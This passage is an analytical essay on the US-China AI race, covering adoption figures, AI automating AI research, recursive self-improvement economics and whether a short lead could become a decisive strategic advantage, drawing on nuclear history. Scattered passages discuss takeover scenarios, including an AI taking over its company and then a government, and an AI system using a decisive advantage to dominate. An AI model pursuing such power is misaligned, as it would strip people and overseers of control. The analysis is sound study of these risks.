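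The plan's most quoted target is for "smart terminal devices" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The target doesn't specify 70 per cent of what. Smart terminals include AI-powered phones, internet-connected cars and wearable gadgets, so China could get much closer to the target just through people replacing their phones. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a translation of a follow-up plan, has a more concrete goal of selecting 1,000 companies as models for the rest of industry.

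Beijing's targets show its ambitions, which Qian warns Americans often mistake for achievements. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) found that wide use would very likely decide who benefits most from AI, but could not determine which country was ahead. China led in patents for AI applications in many industries, but a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention.

### Which country uses AI more

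Surveys and Microsoft's estimates give very different figures for the share of people who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

| Source of the count | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| National surveys | Late 2025 | 54.6% of working-age adults | 42.8% of the whole population |
| Microsoft | January to March 2026 | 31.3% of people aged 15 to 64 | 16.4% of people aged 15 to 64 |

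China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) compares the two surveys and concludes that China is behind. But only the Chinese percentage includes children and pensioners. China has roughly 960 million people aged 15 to 64. If nine in ten of its 602 million generative AI users were in that age group, about 56 per cent of its working-age people were using the technology, slightly more than in the United States.

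Chinese use has kept growing since then. It rose by 25 percentage points during 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026), and had passed half the population by June, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Both outlets are state media reporting an official Chinese agency's count, which includes anyone who used a generative AI product even once in the previous six months.

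Microsoft's estimate for China is probably much too low. It implies fewer than 160 million working-age users, about a quarter of the official total. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that Microsoft relies mainly on data from Windows computers and its own products, and lacked consolidated data for China. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe* adds that Microsoft counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools even once, so its figures are no better a guide to regular use than the official ones.

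The country that makes the best AI models doesn't necessarily use AI the most. Microsoft's figure for AI use among working-age Americans rose to 33.0 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which put the United States 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates was first with 70.1 per cent, although its models are far behind the frontier.

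Figures for companies are even harder to compare. China Innovation Watch reports that the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI rose from 9.6 to 47.5 per cent in one year, a jump that might partly reflect a loose definition of use. A McKinsey survey found that 88 per cent of organisations worldwide used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 23 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents.

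Ding's theory is about how much a technology raises output across the economy, and the available data don't show which country is ahead on that measure. Chinese users mostly ask chatbots questions, and only 10.8 per cent of them generate code. Americans may use AI more intensively at work than the number of users suggests.

### Can wide use make up for a weaker model?

For many jobs, a model that is a few months behind is good enough. In a Bloomberg Businessweek test carried by El Financiero, seven American and Chinese models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. A small OpenAI model did it for $4.35, so Chinese models aren't the only cheap ones.

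Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its founder says he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem, and he still does for work that customers are waiting for. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese models. These companies increase China's share of the model market, but they also spread the use of AI in America, which is what counts in Ding's theory.

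Anthropic, by contrast, thinks model capability is the most important part of the competition. On this view a better model does more with every hour of use, and a large enough gap makes the follower's earlier adoption irrelevant. How large the gap must be depends on how quickly new models make AI more valuable. Let *v* be the factor by which the value of the same amount of AI use grows in a year, and let *L* be the follower's lag in years. To get as much value as the leader, the follower needs

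*v*^*L* times as much use.

If value doubles every year, a follower seven months behind needs 1.5 times as much use as the leader to make up for the lag, which is quite possible. If value grows tenfold a year, the follower needs 3.8 times as much. If a third of the leader's workers use AI and all of the follower's do, the follower has three times as much use. That would make up for a lag of 19 months if value doubles every year, but less than six months if it grows tenfold. Nobody has measured *v*, and it probably varies a lot from one kind of work to another.

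The formula is crude in ways that favour each side. Companies often keep using an old model long after a better one comes out. An American company that takes a year to switch may be working with a weaker model than a Chinese company that switches at once. But heavy use needs chips, which China is short of, so China might not be able to run AI for everyone who wanted it.

The formula also fails for tasks that the weaker model can't do at all. For example, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in one of the British and American governments' hacking tests, and having more people use it would not make up for that. The case for putting capability first is therefore strongest in hacking, scientific discovery and other work where one success is worth a great deal, and weakest in everyday office and factory work.

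Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might break the historical pattern by replacing workers so quickly that it drives its own spread. If a model could install itself in a company and do the work without much human help, a country would need fewer trained engineers. The country with the best model might then also become the biggest user.

### Regaining the two kinds of lead

A country that falls behind in building models needs chips, researchers and new or copied methods to regain the lead, but one that falls behind in using them can start by buying or downloading someone else's. South Korea, for example, rose from 25th to 18th in Microsoft's AI adoption ranking in the second half of 2025, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*. A fashion for ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese animators Studio Ghibli brought in millions of new users. American models had also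 become much better at Korean, with GPT-3.5 scoring 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam and GPT-5 scoring 100.

But rebuilding companies around AI takes much longer than getting people to try a chatbot, and better models alone won't be enough if staff lack the skills or if rules make AI too burdensome to use. This slowness also protects a country that is already ahead in using AI, because it keeps its trained staff and reorganised companies even if a foreign rival releases a better model.

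The United States could therefore lose its lead in models and still use AI more widely than China. American companies would have American models a few months behind the best, and they could also run the Chinese ones if those stayed open-weight. The United States could also keep its lead in models while China pulled ahead in use, and releasing a better model might do little to change that. Slowing frontier development would directly threaten only the American lead in models, as long as companies could keep using the models they already had.

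## Whether AI that does AI research would make a lead grow

Chinese models have trailed American ones by roughly the same number of months since late 2024. Many people expect the gap to grow as AI systems do more of the work of building AI systems, because the company with the best model would also have the best help in making the next one.

### How a lead could feed on itself

In a hypothetical case, two companies each use their latest model to help develop the next one, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did. The leader takes eight months to get from its first model to its second, just over five to reach its third, and about three and a half to reach its fourth. The follower starts six months later and takes the same time for each step.

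| Model | Leader finishes | Follower finishes | Leader's best model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 6 | First |
| Second | Month 8 | Month 14 | Third |
| Third | Month 13 | Month 19 | Fifth |

The follower stays six months behind because each model gives it the same help the leader had six months earlier. But the leader makes more and more progress in six months, and by month 19 it is two models ahead. Research feedback can therefore widen the gap in capability while the lag in months stays the same.

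The lag in months grows only if the follower gets less help from an equally good model than the leader did. Epoch AI thinks this could happen, because companies with more compute can run more copies of their best AI on their own research. The gap in capability could then widen even if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stayed the same.

A leader can also keep rivals from using its best AI for research. The newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, except that it refuses some topics and gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI.

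### Predictions of a growing lead

Anthropic expects the feedback loop between compute and better algorithms to tighten as models do more of the research. In its optimistic scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, so China can't match a new American model until 2029 or 2030. Research feedback is only part of the reason, because the scenario also assumes that Washington has tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation, either of which could lengthen the lead on its own.

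In Anthropic's more pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies are close to parity, partly because they have kept using American models for their own AI research. Anthropic therefore accepts that AI research assistants can help a follower too.

The best-known account of a runaway lead is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By the middle of 2027 its agents do most of the research and progress is ten times as fast. China is still only a few months behind as superintelligence approaches, but because progress is faster, those months amount to a larger gap in capability.

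A three-month lead equals 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent pace of 14 points a year. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 35 points, about the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario was roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that he thought progress would probably be slower. Experts disagree about whether such an acceleration will happen at all. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University research centre's report on a July 2025 workshop, records that some participants thought a dramatic acceleration possible, while others saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

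### How much research AI already does

Anthropic published the most detailed measurement, its R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement in a task) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 on 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude had not reached AL5 on anything Anthropic measured.

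IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate copy of Claude gave the ratings. If Claude overestimates its own contribution, the score could be too high, though the same bias would not easily explain a rise from 1 to 26 per cent.

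The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If that 26 per cent took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps people with most of the other work, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time.

Anthropic had relied on weaker evidence earlier in the year. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models. Claude was scoring so well on most of the tests of independent work that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic had based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

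OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own, and that the typical researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices.

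OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude does well on clearly specified experiments but remains far behind at choosing which goals to pursue.

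Agent hours and lines of code measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers. Neither company has published a measurement of how much sooner its next model will arrive.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute. The more capable model makes researchers more productive, and they find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates by itself if

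(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year, and they assume research effort has roughly tripled each year. A 1 per cent increase in effort has therefore improved algorithms by about 1 per cent, so the return is about 1.

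They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability from Epoch AI's data on compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the loop sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive.

Nobody has measured that last effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold boost. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI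 helps them and labour is only one input to research.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which includes improvements made after the first stage of training. With a tenfold gain, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already sustain itself if the engineers' fourfold boost were accurate. With the boosts of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the effect is only 2 to 4 per cent a point, which is too small to sustain the loop at either rate of algorithmic improvement.

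Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They point out that Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### What a lead adds to the leader's speed

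A feedback loop that can't sustain itself may still widen a leader's lead. The table applies the same reported boosts to a seven-point lead, which is about six months of progress. It assumes that better algorithms add about seven points a year to a company's score, a rate inferred from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, and that this rate rises in proportion to research effort.

| Reported boost from AI since February 2025 | Gain in research effort per point | Extra effort from a seven-point lead | Extra points a year for the leader |
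|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 16% | 1 |
| 2 times | 4% | 35% | 2.5 |
| 4 times | 9% | 83% | 6 |

Even the middle row's advantage of 2.5 points a year would widen a seven-point gap by more than a third in a year if nothing else changed. The bottom row's advantage would nearly double the gap. These are upper estimates, because they treat a boost to people's work as a boost to everything research needs, and because they leave out spillover, which tends to narrow the gap.

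### What slows the loop

An AI agent can write an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still needs chips. Epoch AI estimates, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. If chips are the scarce input, thousands of extra AI researchers will mostly wait for them. Economists' estimates of how well extra labour can replace extra experiments are inconclusive. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any earlier month since its records began in January 2025, but its supply of compute had grown too.

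A shortage of chips would slow the leader's acceleration without necessarily helping the follower, which has even fewer of them.

Progress also slows when AI improves only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes the first stage almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until somebody improves the second stage. Anthropic has run into a similar problem because Claude now writes the company's code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to make AI progress come in spurts.

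New ideas also tend to get harder to find. In industries from farming to computer chips, companies have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady. The same is true of software if AI does not help with the research, according to work cited by Cunningham and colleagues from Epoch AI and from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. This slows the leader more than a follower that copies, because the leader has to find the ideas that the follower can reuse.

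However, some ideas, like the Transformer, help a company more if it has a lot of compute. One study of the first stage of training found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. At those rates, two years of the same research would make the largest training runs about six times as efficient and small ones just over twice as efficient. A Chinese company that could do only smaller runs would gain less from a published method than its American rivals. Cunningham and colleagues add that the difference may partly reflect what researchers chose to work on, since companies with growing supplies of compute look for methods that suit large models.

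### Followers have research assistants too

*China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are also pursuing self-improving AI as they try to close the gap with Anthropic. They can use their own models, which are months behind, and Anthropic says they also use American models directly as research tools.

AI agents are good at well-defined tasks and poor at deciding what is worth doing. A follower has more well-defined tasks, because the leader has already shown which ideas work. Reproducing a reasoning model after o1 came out, for example, was a clearer goal than inventing one. AI assistants could therefore speed up copying more than they speed up invention, at least until they get much better at choosing research goals. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do, but if so, spillover would keep growing alongside research feedback.

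Restrictions like those on Fable 5 would reduce this benefit without removing it. A company that wants help building AI mostly needs help with programming, and Anthropic can't make Claude worse at programming for its rivals without also making it worse for its customers. Chinese models are also closer to American ones in agentic coding than in most other abilities, so a Chinese company that lost access to Claude could still use a nearly comparable model of its own.

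### What a growing lead would look like

The lag hasn't grown so far. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave six to seven months. Both estimates are close to the average lag since 2023.

The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model did grow, from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But the gap had already reopened during 2025, before Claude led even 1 per cent of Anthropic's research, so AI's work on AI research is unlikely to be the main cause.

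Mythos Preview looked like a better candidate, because its score on Anthropic's version of the capability index jumped far above the earlier trend. The analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may simply have trained a larger model with more compute, in which case progress could slow again. Anthropic's models may also score higher on its own index than they would on Epoch AI's.

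The lack of a trend is weak evidence about the future. Companies take months to turn research into a released model, so the rise in Claude's share of the work between February and August 2026 may not affect the lag until 2027. By then, the new limits on rented chips and distillation could also be slowing Chinese companies, so a growing lag alone would not show the cause. Each side's yearly progress would be more informative.

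| Leader's yearly progress | Follower's yearly progress | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | Stays the same | Research feedback, or more compute for the leader |
| Stays the same | Slows down | Limits on chips or distillation |
| Speeds up | Speeds up | Feedback or spillover is helping both |

To separate the effect of feedback from that of compute, researchers would need to know how much compute each new model took. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this, along with how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Comparable figures from Chinese companies would show whether the leader gets more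 from its models than the followers do.

Competition among American companies offers another test, because chip controls don't restrict them. If the best model gave its owner a large and lasting advantage in research, one company should be pulling away from the others. In November 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still within four points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index. The test is imperfect, since all three companies have strong AI research assistants and can learn from one another.

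A growing lead would also appear late in public scores. A company that kept its best model for its own research would benefit from it while its public score stayed the same.

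## Whether a temporary lead can have permanent results

A leader could win permanently, even if its lead never grew, by doing something irreversible while it was ahead. The extreme case is what Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014, chapter 5) calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to dominate the world. A country, a company or an AI system could hold this advantage, and it might choose not to use it. If it used the advantage to become the one body able to solve the world's major coordination problems, Bostrom would call it a singleton.

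Most technologies have never given anyone lasting power. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison may have won that race, but he only got rich, and every developed country has electricity today. Anyone who expects a short lead in AI to be permanent has to explain what makes AI different.

Bostrom argues that whether a temporary lead has permanent results depends on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasted a few days, a project that began it three months before its nearest rival would finish before the rival started. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it lasted months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

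### Gaps in earlier races

Bostrom's chapter lists the years in which countries first acquired six strategic technologies, to help judge how far apart AI projects might be. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, puts the usual gap at a few months to a few years. The table below shows the first two countries to acquire each of these technologies. It uses the date of each country's first successful test, except for multiple-warhead missiles, where it uses entry into service, so some dates differ from Bostrom's.

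| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
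| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |

The hydrogen bomb gap shrinks to nine months if one counts a Soviet device of August 1953 that got only part of its power from fusion. China's lag in AI of about half a year is well within the range of these gaps. None of the leaders in the table came to dominate the world. The atomic bomb is the best test of Bostrom's idea, because for four years only one country had the most destructive weapon yet built.

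### Why the atomic monopoly did not last

According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb. The United States built one first by committing far more money and people than any other country. At its peak, the American project employed about one American in a thousand.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States much less military power than it seems to in hindsight. The country had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble each one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, and these needed bases in Britain or elsewhere within reach of the Soviet Union. When the Air Force practised an attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, not one crew completed its mission as planned, according to Curtis LeMay, the general in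 charge.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the committee didn't think the attack would force a surrender or keep the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the war against Germany and had kept fighting.

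The United States first tried to use its position to bargain. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed a United Nations agency that would control all dangerous atomic work and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and rejected the plan.

Some Americans wanted to use force. Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy the atomic capacity of any country that was not a firm ally. The mathematician John von Neumann strongly supported preventive war, according to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, because he thought war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested an ultimatum to create a world government. The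 US government never adopted these ideas. A major policy review in 1950, after the monopoly had ended, rejected preventive war because many Americans would find it repugnant and because an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow give in.

The United States also tried to keep others from getting the materials. By the end of the war, it and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but Ord explains that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to have kept control for long. The Soviet Union also had spies inside the American project, and uranium captured in Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. *Notes on Dark Sun* adds that the United States gave the Soviet Union a lot through Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies to allies.

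American officials also misjudged how much time they had. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes them as obsessed with when another country would get the bomb. Their intelligence agencies thought the most likely date was mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came almost four years earlier.

Bostrom thinks the United States might still have turned its nuclear monopoly into lasting control. It could have built a large arsenal quickly and threatened to destroy any other country's atomic programme, or it could have traded its head start for a much stronger United Nations. Threats had some plausibility as a strategy, because the arsenal was small partly by choice. Many scientists left the weapons laboratory after the war, and officials shut down one of the three plutonium reactors. But the United States had just sent most of its soldiers home, and it would have had to mobilise again to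 attack a recent ally. By the time it had more than a hundred bombs, its monopoly was almost over.

The American atomic monopoly may have had permanent results short of domination. Japan surrendered days after the atomic bombings, and Truman then refused Stalin's request to occupy part of the northern island of Hokkaido. The United States controlled the occupation, and Japan is still its ally. Historians disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to cause the surrender, so the bomb may have been only part of the cause.

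### Would a faster race make a short lead decisive?

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that a lead of between four months and three years could be long enough to have permanent results. He was responding to people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, and to spread too widely for one project to get far ahead.

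Kokotajlo began with military history, noting that iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. He thought that Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the combined armies of 1910, and that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead had been, and at 100 times as fast, about four months would be enough.

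Kokotajlo argued that a project could get that far ahead without discovering more than everyone else put together, by using everything its rivals published while keeping its own discoveries secret. Spies and careless employees would reveal some of these, but he didn't expect them to do so 10 or 100 times as fast as before. Even with spies inside the American project, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. He put the chance that some project would be able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more, even if AI progress was gradual.

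A few months later he found a mistake in his argument. He had treated a lead measured in secret discoveries as if it were a lead measured in time. Suppose the field makes ten discoveries a year and the leader has 30 that its rivals lack, which puts it three years ahead. If progress then speeds up tenfold, to 100 discoveries a year, a lead of 30 discoveries is worth less than four months, and the leader would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

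Kokotajlo compared competing AI projects to two cars joining a motorway, with published research as a wind that pushes both equally. If the wind provides nine-tenths of the push, the distance between the cars grows only slightly, but they speed up so much that the lead, measured in time, becomes much shorter.

This mistake matters because a faster race doesn't bring the leader any closer to world domination unless its stock of secrets also grows. With these numbers, domination takes a lead of 300 discoveries, which is 30 years at the old speed and three years at ten times that speed. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how much the leader keeps to itself, and in AI so far, followers have learned a great deal from what leaders publish and sell.

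Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of four months to three years would probably be enough in a fast race, and that leads of this length were common. He thought a company that did about 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He expected such a company to take over its own government through lobbying and other influence, perhaps after its AI had taken over the company, so it would not need to defeat an army. By his rule, a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

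### The case that months could decide

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, that he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers. He thinks a century of military progress might then take less than a decade, and a lead of one to three years could be decisive.

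Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he puts the American lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. The American-led coalition had no more troops or tanks than Iraq, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that if AI improved itself quickly enough, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones. He also thinks the first superintelligent systems might win through hacking, small drone swarms or new biological weapons before anyone had deployed those systems widely.

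He expects this advantage to overcome even nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the war can't show whether a technological lead would defeat a country that did. The United States also defeated Iraq's army without gaining control of the country, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. Mateusz adds that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was by any measure stronger than its opponents.

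Time is another problem for the argument. The coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, while a lead in AI starts out as a lead in software and designs. Hacking is the most plausible way for a lead of months to matter, because a hacking tool needs no factory. Finding and destroying every nuclear missile would require building sensors, drones and interceptors. The most specific estimate is in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, where the blogger pimpale thinks a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

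If that is right, a follower six months behind would have AI as good as the leader's original system for at least the last 18 months of the leader's preparations. It could use that AI to look for weaknesses in its own defences. Pimpale expects the leader to stay ahead because it could respond to each new defence faster than the follower could invent another. But the follower only needs enough surviving warheads to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, and some ways of protecting its warheads, such as building more missiles, don't require advanced AI.

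### Rivals that don't wait

A rival could also attack before the leader was ready. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this risk follows from the assumptions behind a race. The first superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it increased military power too suddenly for rivals to keep up and could defeat nuclear deterrence. But if China or Russia believed that an American project would do this, it would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first, with hacking, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike.

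Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. It might keep the project secret, but that would be hard because the project would need so much electricity and so many chips. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to slow down for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because China can keep up if it can steal the results and has more reason to attack if it can't.

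Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a similar argument in 2025, but thought the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country would have little reason to try to dominate the world with AI, because it would expect its rivals to spy on the project, disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb its data centres.

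This kind of deterrence is less reliable than the nuclear kind. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a company could keep its best model for its own use, so a rival might not learn of a breakthrough until too late. Attacking another nuclear power's territory is also extremely dangerous, and sabotage often only delays the rival. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its weapons programme in secret.

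Still, the threat protects whichever country is behind. If a Chinese company took the lead, the United States might not have to regain it to prevent Chinese domination, because it would still have nuclear forces and the ability to disrupt a Chinese project. In a crisis, however, it might have to choose between accepting the danger and risking a war.

### Races against rivals that weren't running

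Countries have also raced to catch up with rivals that were not ahead. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on extreme risks, describes two cases in which American experts pushed for a crash programme because they believed a dangerous enemy was ahead.

The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. Their fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But by June 1942 Hitler had decided against a full atomic programme, because it would take too long and the war effort needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans did not know this and kept going. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

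The other case was the missile gap of the late 1950s. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union might have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on the problem and declined his pension plan because he didn't expect to live to collect it. He later learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles ready when the United States had about 40. Belfield thinks the mistake brought the American missile build-up forward by around five years.

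Governments can also underestimate a rival, as Washington did when it misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have a nuclear bomb. Anyone can test Chinese AI models and see that China's effort is real, but outsiders can't measure whether Beijing wants to use AI for world domination. In early 2025, Mateusz found evidence that Beijing wanted China to lead in AI and use it for economic and military strength, but no evidence that it sought a decisive advantage over the United States. An American project to gain such an advantage could give Beijing a reason to start its own.

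### What a leader would choose

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and it didn't start a war to keep its monopoly. Grace reports that Bostrom expects an AI system with a decisive advantage to be more likely than a human group to use it. A government offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would almost certainly refuse, but an AI system with ambitious goals and no fear of loss might accept. A company might prefer to sell its technology, since most inventions are worth more when many people use them.

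Fear can also push a leader to act even if it has no wish to rule. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom warns of new weapons that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. If two countries had such weapons, each might attack because it expected the other to.

Katzke and Futerman think two countries can avoid this because each would rather hold back than race if it trusts the other to do the same. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, it would need to think the chance was better than even. The result depends on how badly a race would turn out even for the winner. They expect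 it to go badly, because the winner might lose control of its AI, or the few people who controlled it might end democracy at home.

### The assumptions a final lead needs

For a lead of a few months in AI to end in permanent domination, all of these must be true:

1. AI gives the leader enough military power to defeat a rival with nuclear weapons, including the rival's ability to retaliate.
2. The leader can build and use that power before the follower catches up far enough to defend itself.
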